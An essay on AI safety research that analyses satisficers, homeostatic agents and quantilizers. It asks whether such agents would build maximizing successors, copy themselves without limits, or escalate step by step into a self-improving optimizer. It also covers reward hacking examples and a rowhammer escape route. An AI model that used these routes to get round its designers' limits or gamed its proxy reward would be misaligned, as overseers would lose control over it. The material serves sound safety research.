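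Rescaling was harder to learn in practice. The researchers tested their agents on repeated choices among slot machines, a boat-racing game on a grid, and a simple navigation task. Rescaling was promising on the slot machines but fell short in the other settings, and the cruder subtraction method was generally more stable. A maximizer only has to learn which action is best, whereas an agent that rescales its target needs accurate values for all of them. Early in training, the agents underestimated what they could earn, so they took the most rewarding actions at the start of each episode and overshot. They later learned to avoid rewards toward the end to bring the total back down. An agent with a moderate target can therefore act like a maximizer part of the time because its estimates are wrong.

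A later version learned its upper and lower limits separately. With a million training steps, its rescaling performed as well as subtraction on the slot machines and the boat race, but it still did poorly on the navigation task. Heitzig then moved the project from learning to planning. Agents can't build other agents in any of these environments, so the experiments give no direct evidence about successors.

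### Would an aspiration-based agent build a maximizer?

Suppose the household wants 21 apples and the robot could build an apple maximizer that would collect 21 million. Building it for certain would far overshoot the target. But step 2 allows the robot to pair this action with staying at home, and step 3 then gives building the maximizer a probability of one in a million. More generally, if the total cannot fall below zero, an agent with target t can have at most a t/M probability of building a successor whose expected total is M, because a higher probability would raise the overall average above t.

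This protects against successors that overshoot by a lot, but only if the total can't be negative. If it can, an agent can build either a temperature maximizer or a temperature minimizer with equal probability, as in the climate lottery, and the two cancel out in expectation. Jessica Taylor's lottery exploited the same gap in Armstrong's two-AI design.

The limit also doesn't stop the robot from building a powerful successor whose sole aim is to bring home exactly 21 apples. The successor's expected total is 21, or close enough that an occasional different choice by the robot makes up the difference, so the robot may build it with a probability of 1 or nearly 1. The theorem still holds, because it applies whether the successor hits the target by shopping or by taking control of every orchard in the region.

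Whether the robot would want to build the successor depends on how it picks its two actions. The basic algorithm leaves that choice arbitrary, so the robot has no reason to build the successor or to avoid building it. But designers will often want more consistent results, and Dima and colleagues suggest favoring actions that lead to low variance. A tireless successor that secures exactly 21 apples every time has about the lowest variance possible, so a robot with this preference would have a reason to build it.

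Heitzig has proposed asking for a probability of success well below 100 percent, so that the agent does not end up maximizing that probability. An agent that must succeed with probability exactly 0.95 has no reason to push its own efforts to 0.9999. The proposal is less effective at keeping the agent from building a hard optimizer as its successor. If the optimizer would succeed with probability 0.9999 and doing nothing would always fail, the agent can reach 0.95 by building the optimizer about 95 percent of the time.

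A footnote in *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* (2024) says the agent might "outsource" maximization and connects this to reflective stability. It suggests an additional rule, "do not cause maximization by other agents", but places this "beyond the scope of the project at the moment". The framework also treats the agent as entirely separate from its environment, so the question of the agent rewriting its own code cannot come up. A helper that receives a sub-task counts as part of the environment, and the agent needs to predict only what the helper will deliver.

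The safety criteria might discourage the robot from building another AI. The penalty on unpredictability would count against creating a powerful helper under the robot's command, because the robot could use it to make the world much less predictable. The penalty would be less reliable against a successor outside the robot's control, which might make the future more predictable by keeping the outcome on target. The comparison with a default policy looks more promising, since people sent to get apples hardly ever build an AI to do it.

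Designers could also make the target cover the agent's successors. Dima and colleagues show that a goal can set an upper limit on the probability of an undesired event, such as ending in a bad state. If the existence of a hard optimizer were one of those events, the agent would be guaranteed to keep its probability below the limit. The guarantee would depend on a world model that can identify a hard optimizer in any form, including a program that looks harmless at first.

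### Homeostatic agents

Living things keep many quantities near a healthy level, such as temperature and the amount of water in the body, and too much can harm them as surely as too little. Biologists call this homeostasis. Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025) that AI agents should have goals of the same kind. Each objective has a setpoint, and the agent loses points for missing it in either direction:

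score = −Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − sᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the actual level of objective i, sᵢ is its setpoint, and wᵢ is a weight for its importance. With a setpoint of 100 paperclips and a weight of 1, an agent loses 100 points for having 90 or 110 paperclips and 1 point for having 99.

The homeostatic agent's score penalizes gambles even when their expected total meets the target. An equal chance of 0 or 200 paperclips averages 100, which would satisfy Heitzig's basic agent, but the homeostatic agent loses 10,000 points either way, so it will not gamble on building a paperclip maximizer.

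Pihlakas expects such an agent to rest once every objective is close enough to its setpoint. Squaring the error encourages this because the returns diminish. Reducing an error from 10 to 9 lowers the penalty by 19, while reducing it from 1 to 0 lowers it by only 1, so an agent with limited time will usually do better by working on something else. But an agent that simply maximizes the score can always gain a little more by becoming more certain that there are 100 paperclips. It holds back because its time is better spent elsewhere, and a helper can remove that reason.

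A commenter on Pihlakas's post objected with the example of an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin but is also lazy, in the sense that every thought and action is slightly unpleasant to it. The AI will not build a fortress around the bin, because that is too much work. But it could rent a server and copy its own code without the part that makes it lazy. The copy would work without rest to make the 100 paperclips more secure. The commenter argued that having several objectives does not help, because the AI can pursue its other objectives while the copy builds the fortress.

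Pihlakas agreed that this could happen and said homeostasis is necessary but not sufficient for alignment. Pihlakas disputed the assumption that the copy would have no downside for the main agent, since the main agent would be held responsible for whatever the copy did. A properly built copy would also share all of the main agent's setpoints, and would stop working on the walls when they began to harm its other objectives. Someone who orders 100 paperclips probably intends to take them away, so the agent may not need to guard them.

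The point about shared setpoints is the strongest of these, because it limits the damage to things the designers left off the list. It doesn't explain why the agent would build an equally restrained copy. If the agent's work leaves an expected penalty of 4 points and a more diligent copy would reduce this to 0.01, building the copy gains 3.99 points. The agent will build it unless doing so adds a larger penalty, and responsibility for the copy adds a penalty only if one of the agent's objectives includes it. On this reading, the homeostatic agent is less stable than the doubly bounded satisficer, which is indifferent between hitting its band comfortably and hitting it with near certainty. Pihlakas lists coordinating several agents as an open problem and expects it to need a hierarchy of authority in which those at the top are liable for what their subordinates do.

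Pihlakas (2024) also introduced simple grid environments for testing whether agents respect such goals, in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*. Pihlakas's *Research agenda for training aligned AIs* (2025) argues that current systems lack natural conditions for stopping. Instead of relying on training, Heitzig's team assumes that engineers will write the decision algorithm by hand and keep it separate from anything the system learns, which excludes an agent consisting of one large neural network.

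In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are pessimistic about training an AI to be lazy. They expect companies not to try, because tenacious agents are more profitable, and they think even a large international effort would produce only "something like a surface patch". They doubt that training would reliably find a deeper laziness, which would have to survive as the AI reflected on itself and grew, and would also have to keep it from ever wanting to build an AI that was not lazy. A hand-written rule would survive reflection and growth as long as the agent could not edit it. It would not necessarily prevent the agent from building an AI that was not lazy, because a rule that asks only for 21 apples still permits the agent to build something else to fetch them.

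## The quantilizer's rule and what it guarantees

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer takes into account how ordinary a plan is as well as its results, whereas the apple-fetching robot considers only results. Taylor presented it in a 2016 paper, which MIRI's *New paper* summarizes. The quantilizer picks at random from the better options in a set its designers already consider acceptably safe, such as the things a person might do in its place. In the simplest case, it makes a single choice and none of its options creates another agent.

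### The rule

The designers supply a proxy utility function U and a base distribution γ, which gives each action a probability. They also set a fraction q, above 0 and at most 1. A q-quantilizer then takes four steps:

1. Rank the actions by expected proxy utility, highest first.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up base probabilities, until the total reaches q. If an action would take the total past q, count only the part that fits.
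3. Discard everything else.
4. Draw one of the remaining actions at random, with a probability equal to its counted base probability divided by q.

Suppose an AI has one morning to make money on the stock market, and its base distribution describes what human traders would do. Suppose also that one in a thousand of those traders would act recklessly enough to crash the market.

| Action | Expected profit (U) | Base probability | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | Maximizer |
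|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash the market and profit from it | 100 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Trade on the morning's news | 10 | 0.049 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Buy shares in well-researched companies | 6 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy an index fund | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the money in the bank | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 0.1-quantilizer keeps all the probability of the crash and the news trade, and a third of the probability of the researched shares. These add up to 0.1, so it multiplies each by ten. With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks, it approaches a maximizer that never takes an action with zero base probability.

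A reader of *Explained simply quantilizers* worried that a very capable AI could fill the top of the ranking with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous action. The reply was that the agent samples from a learned model of what people do and doesn't write the list itself. Splitting an action into variants also splits its probability. If the crash were split into a thousand versions, each would have a base probability of one in a million, and they would still total 0.001. The worry would be justified if the agent gave every item on a list equal weight.

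### Why expected harm grows by at most a factor of 1/q

Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. This is γ(a)/q above the cutoff, 0 below it, and at most γ(a)/q for an action that straddles it. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

The density ratio, Q(a)/γ(a), is how many times more likely action a is under the agent's distribution Q than under the base distribution γ. For a quantilizer, this ratio never exceeds 1/q.

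Now let c(a) be any harm that the proxy leaves out, with c(a) ≥ 0. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the right side is 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution. In MIRI's examples, a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. The proof does not use U, so the bound holds however badly the designers chose the proxy. It also holds even if nobody knows what c is.

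If c is 1 for actions that cause a disaster and 0 for the rest, the expected cost is the probability of a disaster. If the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 100,000 for q = 0.1 and one in 10,000 for q = 0.01. But the bound is relative to the base distribution's risk. If that risk is 5 percent, the bound is 50 percent for q = 0.1, and it is useless for q = 0.01 because it exceeds 100 percent.

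Designers therefore have to trust the distribution, but they don't have to trust every action in it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, where the pick is very likely to be safe. It also raises the problem of where a trusted distribution would come from.

In the trading example, suppose that a crash does 200 units of harm and the other actions do none:

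| Agent | Expected profit | Expected harm | Profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution (q = 1) | 2.39 | 0.2 | 2.19 |
| q = 0.1 | 8.9 | 2 | 6.9 |
| q = 0.05 | 11.8 | 4 | 7.8 |
| q = 0.01 | 19 | 20 | −1 |
| Maximizer | 100 | 200 | −100 |

Each quantilizer's expected harm is exactly 1/q times the base distribution's 0.2, because the only harmful action is at the top of the ranking. A smaller q raises both profit and harm, and the best compromise here is q = 0.05.

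### The optimality theorem

An agent that knew about the harm could skip the crash and make the news trade, for a profit of 10. Taylor's optimality theorem is about an agent that doesn't know which actions are harmful. It has three conditions:

- The hidden cost is never negative, so no action is better than the proxy indicates.
- The designers know that the expected cost under the base distribution is at most some number k, and know nothing else about the cost.
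- They judge a decision rule by its result under the worst cost function that fits these facts.

By the theorem, no rule that keeps expected cost to at most 1/q times the base distribution's, whatever the cost function, has higher expected proxy utility than the q-quantilizer. Suppose all the cost falls on one action. A rule then meets the cost bound only if it makes that action at most 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does. Since the cost could fall on any action, the same cap applies to all of them. A quantilizer gets the most expected proxy utility under this cap because it gives the action with the highest proxy utility as much probability as the cap permits, then the next, until the probabilities add up to 1. It follows that some choice of q also gives the best guaranteed value of proxy utility minus cost.

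The theorem is easier to picture as a game against an opponent who sees the agent's probabilities and then assigns a cost to each action. The only limit is that the average cost under the base distribution can't exceed k, which is 0.2 in the example, so only rare actions can have large costs. The crash can cost 200, because 0.001 × 200 = 0.2, but the index fund can cost only about 0.67. The opponent does the most damage by putting all the cost on the action with the highest density ratio, and the expected damage is k times that ratio. The maximizer makes the crash 1,000 times as likely as the base distribution does, so it loses 200. A quantilizer's density ratio is never above 1/q, so its expected loss is at most k/q.

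This also explains why the quantilizer keeps the top-ranked actions, even though they seem the most suspicious. The reader of *Explained simply quantilizers* who worried about trivial variations suggested sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles instead. In the trading example, a 0.05-quantilizer that dropped the crash would make the news trade every time. The opponent would then move all the cost to the news trade, whose density ratio would be about 20.4, and the guaranteed value would fall from 7.8 to about 5.9. Dropping the top is a good idea only if the designers have some reason to think that the harm is concentrated there. They often will, since proxies tend to fail at extremes, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't take that information into account.

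Rewarding an agent for staying close to human behavior doesn't give the same protection. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that an agent maximizing a weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to people still settles on one action. When there are very many possible actions, each is very rare under the base distribution, so the opponent can make the chosen one enormously harmful. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) studies an alternative remedy to a hard cap, a chi-squared penalty that grows with the agent's average density ratio.

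### When hidden rewards can be positive

The first condition of the theorem is the most doubtful, because the proxy can miss an action's benefits as well as its harms. Carey worked out what happens without this condition, treating an agent's true performance as the proxy reward plus a hidden reward, which may be positive or negative. The agent's base distribution comes from human demonstrations, whose average hidden reward is at least −k. This bound reflects the idea that a teacher who leaves a requirement out of the instructions should still respect it in the demonstrations.

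The best strategy depends on how large the hidden rewards can be:

| Hidden reward of any action | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| At most c, with no lower limit | Quantilizing | Quantilizer's expected proxy reward − [k + (1 − q)c]/q |
| At least −c, with no upper limit | Maximizing or imitating, whichever guarantees more | Highest proxy reward − c, or the demonstrations' average proxy reward − k |
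| No limit in either direction | Imitating | The demonstrations' average proxy reward − k |

With c = 0, the first row is Taylor's case. Even a small positive c can weaken the guarantee a lot. In the trading example, let any action have a hidden reward of up to 1. The 0.1-quantilizer's worst expected loss then rises from 2 to 11, so its guaranteed value falls from 6.9 to −2.1. This happens because the 90 percent of ordinary behavior it discards may contain hidden benefits that offset hidden harms in the part it keeps. The best setting moves from q = 0.05 to q = 0.5, which is much closer to imitation, and the best guarantee drops from 7.8 to about 3.4.

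In the second row, the opponent can give every action the agent favors the full loss of c and offset this with a huge reward on an action the agent neglects. A quantilizer's guarantee then can't exceed the better of the other two. If there are no limits at all, any departure from the demonstrations can lead to unlimited loss, because the opponent can penalize whatever the agent does more often than people do and reward whatever it does less often.

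MIRI mentions a related weakness: quantilizers do poorly if ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Suppose half of all everyday errands eventually prevent a disaster worth 1,000 units of utility and the other half cause one. Imitating people then does no harm on average, but a 0.1-quantilizer keeps only a tenth of the errands, and all of those could come from the harmful half. This is probably a minor problem for an agent that paints a car, but a serious one for an agent whose decisions affect the world for decades.

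### Experiments

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a variant of the quantilizer for agents whose reward signal is wrong in some situations. In one example, a house robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower and so receives the maximum reward. The quantilizing agent explores until it has seen every state, picks one uniformly at random from those whose observed reward is above a cutoff, and stays there. Turner's satisficer similarly picks uniformly among acceptable options.

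"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that if a fraction f of states have a false reward, a quantilizer's average shortfall from the best possible reward of 1 is at most 1 − (1 − √f)². If f is 0.1 percent, the shortfall is at most about 0.06, while an ordinary reward maximizer can lose nearly everything. The proof assumes that high-reward states are plentiful and that the agent can stay in any state. A more general version drops these assumptions but gives a much weaker bound.

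The experiment used a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles, depending on the version, were worth 0.9. With four goal tiles, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, spent almost all its time on the false tile and averaged a true reward of 0.009. Adding randomness to its individual moves raised this only to 0.11. The quantilizing agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, although individual runs varied widely because each agent committed to one tile. With a single goal tile, their average fell to 0.38 for the most lenient cutoff and 0.05 for the strictest. In this experiment, quantilizing worked well only when good options greatly outnumbered bad ones that looked good.

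Carey used human demonstrations and more complex tasks. To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked recorded games by proxy reward, kept the top fraction, and trained a neural network to imitate them.

- **Mountain Car:** the true goal was to drive a car out of a valley to a flag quickly, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. The maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish.
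- **Hopper:** a one-legged robot had to move forward without falling, and the proxy rewarded leaning forward. The maximizer leaned and fell over.
- **Video Pinball:** the proxy was the game score, and the designer didn't want the player to trap the ball between two bumpers. The maximizer trapped it there.

The quantilizers had better true performance than the maximizers in all three tasks, but only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper clearly beat plain imitation. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, so Carey's summary that quantilizing "outperforms baselines" is too generous. The results also don't follow the theory closely. Quantilizing should have done best in Pinball, the only task in which hidden rewards could not be positive, but imitation did better there.

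Carey suggests that practice may fall short of the theorems because the agents see only a sample of the base distribution and because a trained network only approximates the quantilizer's choices. The sample can become very small, since 1 percent of the 380 pinball games is about four.

LessWrong's *Quantilization* entry describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Some commenters on *Explained simply quantilizers* thought a language model would now make one fairly easy to build. The language model would serve as the base distribution, a second model would score its outputs, and the system would keep sampling until an output scored in the top fraction q, which takes about 1/q attempts on average. One of them expected it to perform too poorly to be very useful.

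## Whether a quantilizer would build a maximizer

None of the five actions in the trading example creates another agent. Suppose the AI could also write a program that maximizes profit and put it in charge of the account. This action would probably score highest on the proxy, since a maximizer would find profitable trades that the AI would miss. A satisficer might do this, and a meliorizer would have a reason to. A quantilizer would do it with a probability that depends on how often people in its position would do the same.

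### Why delegation can be rare

When MIRI announced the quantilizer in 2015, it argued for stability on the grounds that building a maximizer is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If delegating to a maximizer counts as "bizarre" under the base distribution, a quantilizer will avoid it, even when the maximizer would achieve more expected utility. *Mild optimization* makes the same claim about self-modification and building a stronger optimizer in the environment. It calls this the key idea in quantilizing, but presents quantilizers only as possible progress toward stable mild optimization.

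"Bizarre" here means improbable, which makes the claim easy to state exactly. Let p be the total probability, under the base distribution, of all the policies that create a maximizer, and suppose that these rank highest. If p is less than q, the quantilizer picks one of these policies with probability p/q. If p is equal to q or greater, they take up the whole of the top fraction, and the quantilizer is certain to create a maximizer. For p = 0.001, the results are:

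| q | p/q | Chance of creating a maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001/0.1 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.001/0.01 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 0.001/0.001 | 100% |

*Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power* gives a formula for the quantilizer in which options tied at the cutoff share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities. This formula gives the same figures however many equally good maximizers the agent could create, as long as p includes the base probability of every one.

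The chance that the quantilizer builds a maximizer depends on p and q, not on how much better the maximizer would do. At q = 0.1 the chance is 1 percent whether the maximizer would earn slightly more than the best ordinary trade or a million times more. The quantilizer therefore fails Yudkowsky's strict test of stability unless p is zero, but it passes Gillen's if p/q is small enough.

The limit also covers maximizers that the agent creates by accident. The 1/q bound applies to the probability of any event that a policy might cause, including the creation of a maximizer, provided that the world reacts to what the agent does and not to how it chose. Designers don't have to define a maximizer or teach the agent to recognize one, as they would to give an aspiration-based agent a rule against hard optimizers.

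*Embedded Agency* takes the opposite view, that quantilization "doesn't seem likely to tile", because a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its algorithm when it improves itself or builds new agents. This is correct about the agent's reasons, but the p/q calculation relies instead on delegation being rare under the base distribution. Where delegation is common, the quantilization rule doesn't favor a quantilizer as the delegate, and a maximizer will usually score higher on the proxy.

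*Embedded Agency* also warns that designers can keep adjusting a quantilizer for what looks like better performance while the risk rises, until it fails, possibly without warning. In the table's example, designers who test the agent 20 times at q = 0.1 have an 82 percent chance of seeing no maximizer, and they may decide that a smaller q is safe. If they lower q to 0.001, the next run is certain to create a maximizer.

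### Gillen's argument from the error bound

In a 2023 reply to Diffractor's post *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, Gillen gave a reason to expect p to be small. Diffractor explains in the post that quantilizing is the best policy for an agent that knows only that its proxy has a small average error under the base distribution. Gillen argued that if the average error really is small, an ordinary quantilizer that chooses its whole policy at the start must be reflectively stable.

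Let U be the proxy utility and V the true utility, and suppose that the average of |U − V| under the base distribution is at most ε. Suppose also that the proxy overrates every policy that creates a maximizer by at least L. These policies alone add at least pL to the average error, so

pL ≤ ε, and therefore p ≤ ε/L

The quantilizer then creates a maximizer with probability at most ε/(qL). If the average error is at most 0.01 and a maximizer would do at least 1,000 units of harm that the proxy misses, p is at most one in 100,000, and a 0.01-quantilizer would create a maximizer at most one time in 1,000. If a maximizer would do that much harm, a larger p would mean that the average error exceeds 0.01.

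The argument covers only harmful maximizers. If L were 0.02, p could be as high as one half, and the agent might well create a maximizer whose goal was very close to the true one. The bound protects people from harmful successors, which is arguably all they need, but it does not ensure that successors are mild.

As Gillen pointed out, most of the difficulty now lies in obtaining the bound. Simple distributions over policies do not clearly separate policies that create optimizers from other policies, so the ones that create optimizers can make up most of the top of the ranking. Suppose the base distribution covers all computer programs, with shorter ones more likely, and the task is to design a drug. A program that searches for a drug can be much shorter than one that contains the finished design, so many of the programs that succeed will be optimizers. Say one program in a million succeeds,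 and nine in ten of those create a maximizer. Then p is only nine in 10 million. At q = 0.01, the agent creates a maximizer about one time in 11,000, but it designs a working drug only one time in 10,000. To succeed every time, it needs a q of one in a million, and then it creates a maximizer 90 percent of the time.

More generally, let s be the total base probability of the policies that do the task well enough, including those that use a maximizer. An agent that has to succeed every time needs a q no larger than s. If the policies that use a maximizer rank highest, the agent creates a maximizer with probability at least p/s, the share of successful policies that use one. This probability can be high even when p is tiny, if s is tiny too.

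Dropping the very top of the ranking looks more attractive here than in general, because designers have a specific reason to expect trouble there. With p = 0.001, an agent that skipped the top 0.001 and drew from the next 0.01 would never create a maximizer. But the designers would have to know p. If it were really 0.005, the remaining maximizers would fill 40 percent of the band. Some maximizers would also work badly enough to rank below the cut.

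### A base distribution of human behavior

A commenter asked Gillen about a base distribution in which the agent always rewrites itself to stop being a quantilizer. Any quantilizer acts as if its proxy had a small average error under its base distribution, so the commenter had been about to conclude that all quantilizers are stable. This quantilizer clearly isn't, since every policy it can draw includes the rewrite. Gillen agreed that the mistake was to assume the bound on the proxy's average error, since an agent can act as if the bound holds when it doesn't.

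The commenter pictured a base distribution made from the behavior of a fairly safe agent, such as a person working through a particular interface. Gillen had in mind a much broader distribution that excludes dangerous behavior and allows most other things, and thought that allowing only known behavior would restrict the agent's abilities too much.

Human behavior has one clear advantage as a base distribution. People are not quantilizers and can't edit their own code, so the distribution doesn't include switching off quantilization. But people can build other agents. The commenter imagined a base distribution in which people are equally likely to build a quantilizer or a maximizer, and saw no reason for the agent to prefer the quantilizer. The calculation supports this. If each has a base probability of 0.01, and the maximizer ranks first and the quantilizer second, a 0.1-quantilizer builds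 each of them 10 percent of the time. A 0.01-quantilizer always builds the maximizer.

How unusual it is to delegate also depends on the task and the date. Someone sent to buy apples will hardly ever write an optimizer, but someone who schedules an airline's flights probably will, because airlines use optimization software. Most such programs are narrow and do little harm. Still, handing a whole task to an AI agent was unusual in 2015 and is now ordinary, so a base distribution built from recent behavior may give less protection than MIRI expected.

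Nobody has access to the true distribution of human behavior, so a trained model has to stand in for it, and the model's errors about rare actions become important. If people would create a maximizer one time in a million but the model does so one time in 10,000, a 0.001-quantilizer's chance of creating one rises from 0.1 percent to 10 percent. Another commenter argued that a very accurate model might predict a single action with near certainty, leaving the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. The variety in a less accurate model's output would come more from the model's flaws than from human behavior. In a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, a proponent of risk-averse AI said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

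In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn examines a quantilizer built on a language model that describes how a good person would do the task. A single answer from the model is about as safe and useful as a random good person's. As q falls, the quantilizer selects less typical answers. When it produces these answers, the model might be imitating an exceptional biologist, or an ordinary one on the best day of their life, but it might also be imitating a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. In that case, a dangerous optimizer could come from the base model without the agent ever choosing to build one.

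Jermyn concluded that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to the extent that it is more powerful. One reply was that quantilizers are meant to be safer than AIs that don't imitate anything, not safer than the imitators. That seems right, but the main issue is then whether the base model is safe.

### Finding out whether a base distribution is safe

Gillen asked how anyone could know, without running an agent, that it is safe enough to serve as the base. The designers would have to run it many times to estimate its expected value, and some of those runs would sample its most dangerous behavior.

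To be 95 percent confident that p is below one in a million, the designers need about 3 million trials in which no maximizer appears. If p is one in a million, those trials have a 95 percent chance of creating at least one. Records of past human behavior avoid this danger, but they come from a period when nobody knew how to make a powerful maximizer, so the designers can't use them to estimate how often people would make one if they knew how.

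Gillen wondered whether there was a way to know without experiments. A fully general method is unlikely. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that the safety of general agents is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can give the right answer for all of them, and that the problem remains intractable under finite limits. It therefore explores weaker standards, such as how hard it would be for an attacker to construct an input that makes the agent dangerous. The paper's argument does not rule out a proof about one particular kind of agent.

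*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) attempts such a proof for an AI that only makes predictions. It groups the predictors that training might produce by how far they fall short of the training objective, and tries to bound the share of dangerous ones in each group. Such a result could give designers reason to trust a predictor as a base model. But it would not show that p is small, because a harmless and accurate predictor of human behavior will still predict that people sometimes build maximizers.

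### The objection from limited bits

In 2021 a critic on LessWrong argued that a quantilizer is effectively a perfect optimizer that must specify its strategy in about log₂(1/q) bits. For q = 0.001 this is about ten bits, enough to pick one item from a list of 1,000.

The argument assumes a base distribution in which a strategy that takes n bits to describe has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. The best n-bit strategy is then probable enough to fill the top 2⁻ⁿ of the ranking by itself, so a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ must do at least as well. Conversely, an optimizer could search a numbered list of random strategies for one in the top 2⁻ⁿ. It would probably find one among the first 2ⁿ or so, and could specify it by its number, which takes about n bits. The quantilizer and the optimizer therefore perform equally well, give or take a few bits. The critic noted that MIRI had already considered controlling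 an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and had not been satisfied, and concluded that quantilizers were a failure.

If the critic is right, a quantilizer will build any maximizer whose program is short enough. A maximizer with an n-bit program has a base probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q of about 2⁻ⁿ will build it if that action ranks highest.

The reply was that the base distribution need not be random. A coffee-making robot that receives random motor commands will almost always lie twitching on the floor. A quantilizer based on those commands needs a tiny q to do anything useful, and a q that small gives it enough bits of choice to specify a program. If people instead operate the robot with a joystick and make coffee about half the time, a 0.25-quantilizer based on their behavior does better than they do and has only two bits of choice. It is equivalent to a superintelligence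 that can output only two bits, which serve as the random seed for an imitation of a human. Those bits select one of four things that a person might have done, and no behavior becomes more than four times as likely as it was under the human distribution.

According to the same reply, the two systems might still differ internally. A superintelligence limited to two bits might find another way to affect the world, such as rowhammer, which alters a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells. The objection is therefore a good reason to avoid random base distributions, but it is much weaker against a human-like base distribution with a moderate q.

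### Making ordinary success more common

Designers can also change p/s by changing the agent's situation. In a 2017 analysis, Armstrong imagined all available actions on a chart of proxy score against hidden cost. In the favorable case, most actions have mediocre scores and low costs, a smaller group has good scores and low costs, and a thin tip has the best scores and very high costs. A quantilizer does well if q is small enough to exclude most of the mediocre actions but large enough that the tip is only a small part of what remains. If high scores always come with high costs, no value of q will work, which Armstrong blamed on the proxy. When the tip consists of policies that create maximizers, p is much smaller than s in the favorable case.

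Armstrong suggested making sure the agent has a safe and easy way to succeed. Suppose its task is to make one paperclip, with utility capped at one. The designers could give the AI some robot arms and leave basic machinery for melting and stretching steel nearby. People can be fairly confident that a safe policy exists because they could work out how to make a paperclip with the same equipment, and if one safe policy works, there are probably many similar ones. As an invented example, suppose the machinery raises s from one in a million to one in ten, while p stays at one in 10 million. The agent can then use a q of 0.1, and its chance of creating a maximizer falls from 10 percent to one in a million.

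For this task, Armstrong preferred a different rule that picks among the actions scoring within some percentage of the best. The cap makes this practical because the designers know the highest possible score. However, the rule has no fixed q, so it loses the 1/q guarantee. If only building a maximizer came close to the best score, the agent would build one, however improbable that action was under the base distribution.

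### What stability costs

The table below compares four base distributions, again with invented numbers. In each case, q equals s, so the agent succeeds every time.

| Base distribution and task | s | p | Chance of creating a maximizer (p/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of approved trades | 1 in 5 | 0 | 0 |
| People making coffee | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| Experts attempting a major discovery | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 10% |
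| Random programs designing a drug | 1 in 1 million | 9 in 10 million | 90% |

An agent limited to the fixed list is stable even in the strict sense, but it can do nothing else. The coffee maker is stable enough for most purposes, and it improves on people only by being more reliable. The expert imitator is the difficult case, because people want a very capable AI mainly for work they rarely succeed at. Its designers could keep q at 0.01, which would limit the chance of a maximizer to one in 10,000, but the agent would then make the discovery only one time in 1,000. *Mild optimization* raises the same concern about the long run, that a quantilizer will tend to fall short of good outcomes if they are very improbable given the status quo.

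Taylor's paper proposed a variant, "targeted-impact" quantilization, that might reduce this trade-off. As MIRI describes it, the agent must have a low impact only in some restricted domain, which may bring more of the benefits of maximizing without a proportional increase in cost. Jermyn could not see how the variant's algorithm differed from ordinary quantilizing, or where the improvement came from.

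Without such a variant, a quantilizer can be both stable and useful only on tasks that people already complete fairly often without building an optimizer. It might still make a major discovery if it could divide the work into steps of that kind, but it would then have to quantilize many times, and the 1/q limit would apply to each choice separately.

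## Quantilizers that choose repeatedly or redesign themselves

When MIRI introduced the quantilizer, it acknowledged that the ordinary version behaves poorly in repeated games. One reason is that an agent can stay within the 1/q limit at every step and still carry out a sequence that people would almost never carry out. Something similar can happen when a quantilizer builds another quantilizer.

### How the limit grows with the number of steps

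Suppose an agent makes T choices and quantilizes each one separately. At every step, no action is more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the limits multiply:

P(sequence under the agent) ≤ (1/q)^T × P(sequence under the base distribution)

For q = 0.1, the agent can make a two-step sequence 100 times as likely as people would, and a five-step sequence 100,000 times as likely.

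This weakens the argument that a quantilizer will avoid building a maximizer because people rarely do it. For example, an AI that manages a trading account could write its own analysis software, connect the software to live prices, let it place small trades, raise the limit on those trades, and finally let it rewrite its own code. If one person in ten would take each step after taking the ones before it, only one in 100,000 would complete all five. But if each step ranks first when it comes up, a 0.1-quantilizer is certain to take all five. It ends up with a self-improving optimizer even though one in ten people in its position would have taken each step.

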